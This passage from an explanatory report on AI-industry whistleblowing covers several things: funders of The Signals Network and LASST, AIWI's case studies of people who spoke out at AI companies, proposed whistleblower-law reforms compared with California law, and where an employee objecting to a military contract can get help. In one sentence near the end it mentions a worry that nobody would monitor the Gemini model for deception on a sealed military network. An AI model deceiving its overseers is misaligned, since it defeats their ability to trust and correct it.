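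Some donors have their own interests in AI policy. The Signals Network thanks the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and The New York Times, which benefits when sources talk to reporters. Its largest known recent grant came from the MacArthur Foundation, a general foundation. MacArthur's *The Signals Network* records $600,000 over three years from 2026. The Signals Network's *Donors and Financials* says the organisation is independent of its donors and may refuse or return gifts that could undermine its credibility.

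LASST has a clearer agenda of its own. It helped to organise a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plan and has criticised xAI. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* lists $150,000 in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn co-founded Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google. None of this shows that LASST would treat a client badly, and its lawyers have a professional duty to put the client's interests first. But a Google employee may reasonably ask who funds the advice before accepting it.

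Outsiders cannot judge how well The Signals Network served 78 people who remain anonymous. The organisation says publicity would have exposed them to serious harm. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the main evidence of the organisation's success is its own account.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

In March 2026 AIWI published a study of people who had spoken out at AI and technology companies. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, the researchers found more than 70 cases and selected those about AI safety risks or the leading AI companies. They have published 22, six named and 16 anonymous. They worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies.

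| Person | Company | Concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" signers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI risks and agreements that silenced staff | OpenAI changed its exit terms |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harm from its products | Influenced British and EU law |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Unsafe working practices and driver assistance | Won two court cases, but remains unemployed |
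| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | He resigned; Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of research on language models | Google forced her out, then changed its ethics work |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an AI tool | Microsoft changed the tool; he kept his job |

Three of the six are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks the true number is probably higher because people do not always disclose it. Three of the six went on to found organisations. Krupski received only about £10,000 in compensation.

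Poulson's case most resembles the resignations of 2026. He spent about a month asking Google to explain the project, then left and criticised it publicly. It is not known whether he had a lawyer.

AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and the researchers could only find cases that had become public. The study would not include someone who complained to her manager, lost her job and signed a confidential settlement, or someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem. An engineer therefore cannot use the sample to estimate how likely she is to succeed or to suffer retaliation.

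Journalists reported the 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Three involved military or other government use of AI, and AIWI says that people raised concerns only after the contract or deployment was under way. One of the three, the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits, is a weak example of whistleblowing because the engineers who expressed concern worked for Anthropic, which then refused the demand.

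Another case shows the limits of anonymity. In February 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with internal records and work out which employees could have seen the leaked information.

### The July 2026 guide to whistleblowing law

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) proposes changes for legislators to make, in new AI laws or by amending general ones. Abra Ganz is an AI policy researcher, and Koch founded AIWI. The table compares the paper's main proposals with California law.

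| Proposal | Position in California |
|---|---|
| Protect reports of danger to public safety, health or national security, whatever the cause and even if nobody broke the law | SB 53 protects only covered employees, and only for three kinds of catastrophic risk |
| Protect contractors, board members, job applicants and outside testers | Mostly employees only |
| Protect people who raise concerns as part of their job | Section 1102.5 already does this |
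| Set fines as a share of revenue, and make managers who retaliate criminally liable | A civil penalty of up to $10,000; retaliation is already a misdemeanour |
| Say expressly that compensation includes lost equity | Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 mentions equity |
| Let foreign workers stay temporarily if retaliation costs them their visa | Outside the state's power, because immigration is a federal matter |

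The proposal on equity responds to how AI labs pay their staff. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. They think courts would probably already compensate a whistleblower for lost equity, but that uncertainty about this discourages people from speaking out.

They also want the agencies that receive reports to have technical experts and fixed deadlines. EU rules require authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond in substance within three months.

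The guide is more cautious about the press. International standards protect public disclosure when the danger is urgent or the authorities have failed to act, but Ganz and Koch do not recommend this for the United States because they consider it unprecedented. That is an overstatement. Federal law already protects some government employees who speak to journalists, as it did the police chief Teresa Chambers, though there is less precedent for protecting private employees.

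The guide proposes no exception for lawful government activity. Its broader test of danger, like Grassley's federal bill, would help employees who doubt that a model works, but not those who object to the war itself.

### Help with an objection to a lawful contract

AIWI tells employees that they do not need to identify a broken law before asking for support. A lawyer's first task is often to find out whether the employee has missed a legal claim. For example, an engineer may think that her only complaint is about the morality of a Pentagon contract. The lawyer may learn by questioning her that her company misreported test results or ignored its published safety framework, or that her manager demoted her after an earlier report. Any of these could give her a claim, even though the contract is lawful.

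Even if an employee has no legal claim, a lawyer can review her agreements for a non-disparagement clause, check when her next shares vest and explain what she would give up by signing a separation agreement. She should get this advice before she announces her resignation, while she can still change the date or negotiate. An ordinary employment lawyer can also do this, and a well-paid researcher may find it quicker to pay for a few hours than to apply to a charity.

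An employee can also get help with a public statement. The Signals Network advises on the risks of talking to the press, and Psst offers media training and can help her publish an account in her own words. A lawyer can remove details that would reveal confidential terms and point out factual claims that the employee could not prove.

However, the organisations differ in whether they would take her case:

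- Whistleblower Aid accepts people who are unsure whether anyone broke the law, but AIWI's profile lists cases with "no suspected law-breaking" as out of scope. That excludes someone who accepts that the contract is lawful.
- LASST's fund is for concerns about the safety of AI systems. Turner's warning that nobody would monitor Gemini for deception on a sealed military network seems to fit, but an objection to war does not.
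- Psst accepts concerns about unethical as well as illegal conduct. But if the facts are already public, the employee must add significantly to what people know.
- The Signals Network helps people who disclose, or are thinking of disclosing, information about a threat or harm to the public interest. It does not require a breach of law.

Psst or The Signals Network might be interested in Kalinowski's complaint that OpenAI had acted too quickly if she had undisclosed evidence of how the company made the decision. A pacifist who only wants to stop working on a military product has no information to disclose, so she does not fit any of these remits well. An employment lawyer would probably help her more, or, if her workplace has one, a union that is seeking a right to refuse such work.
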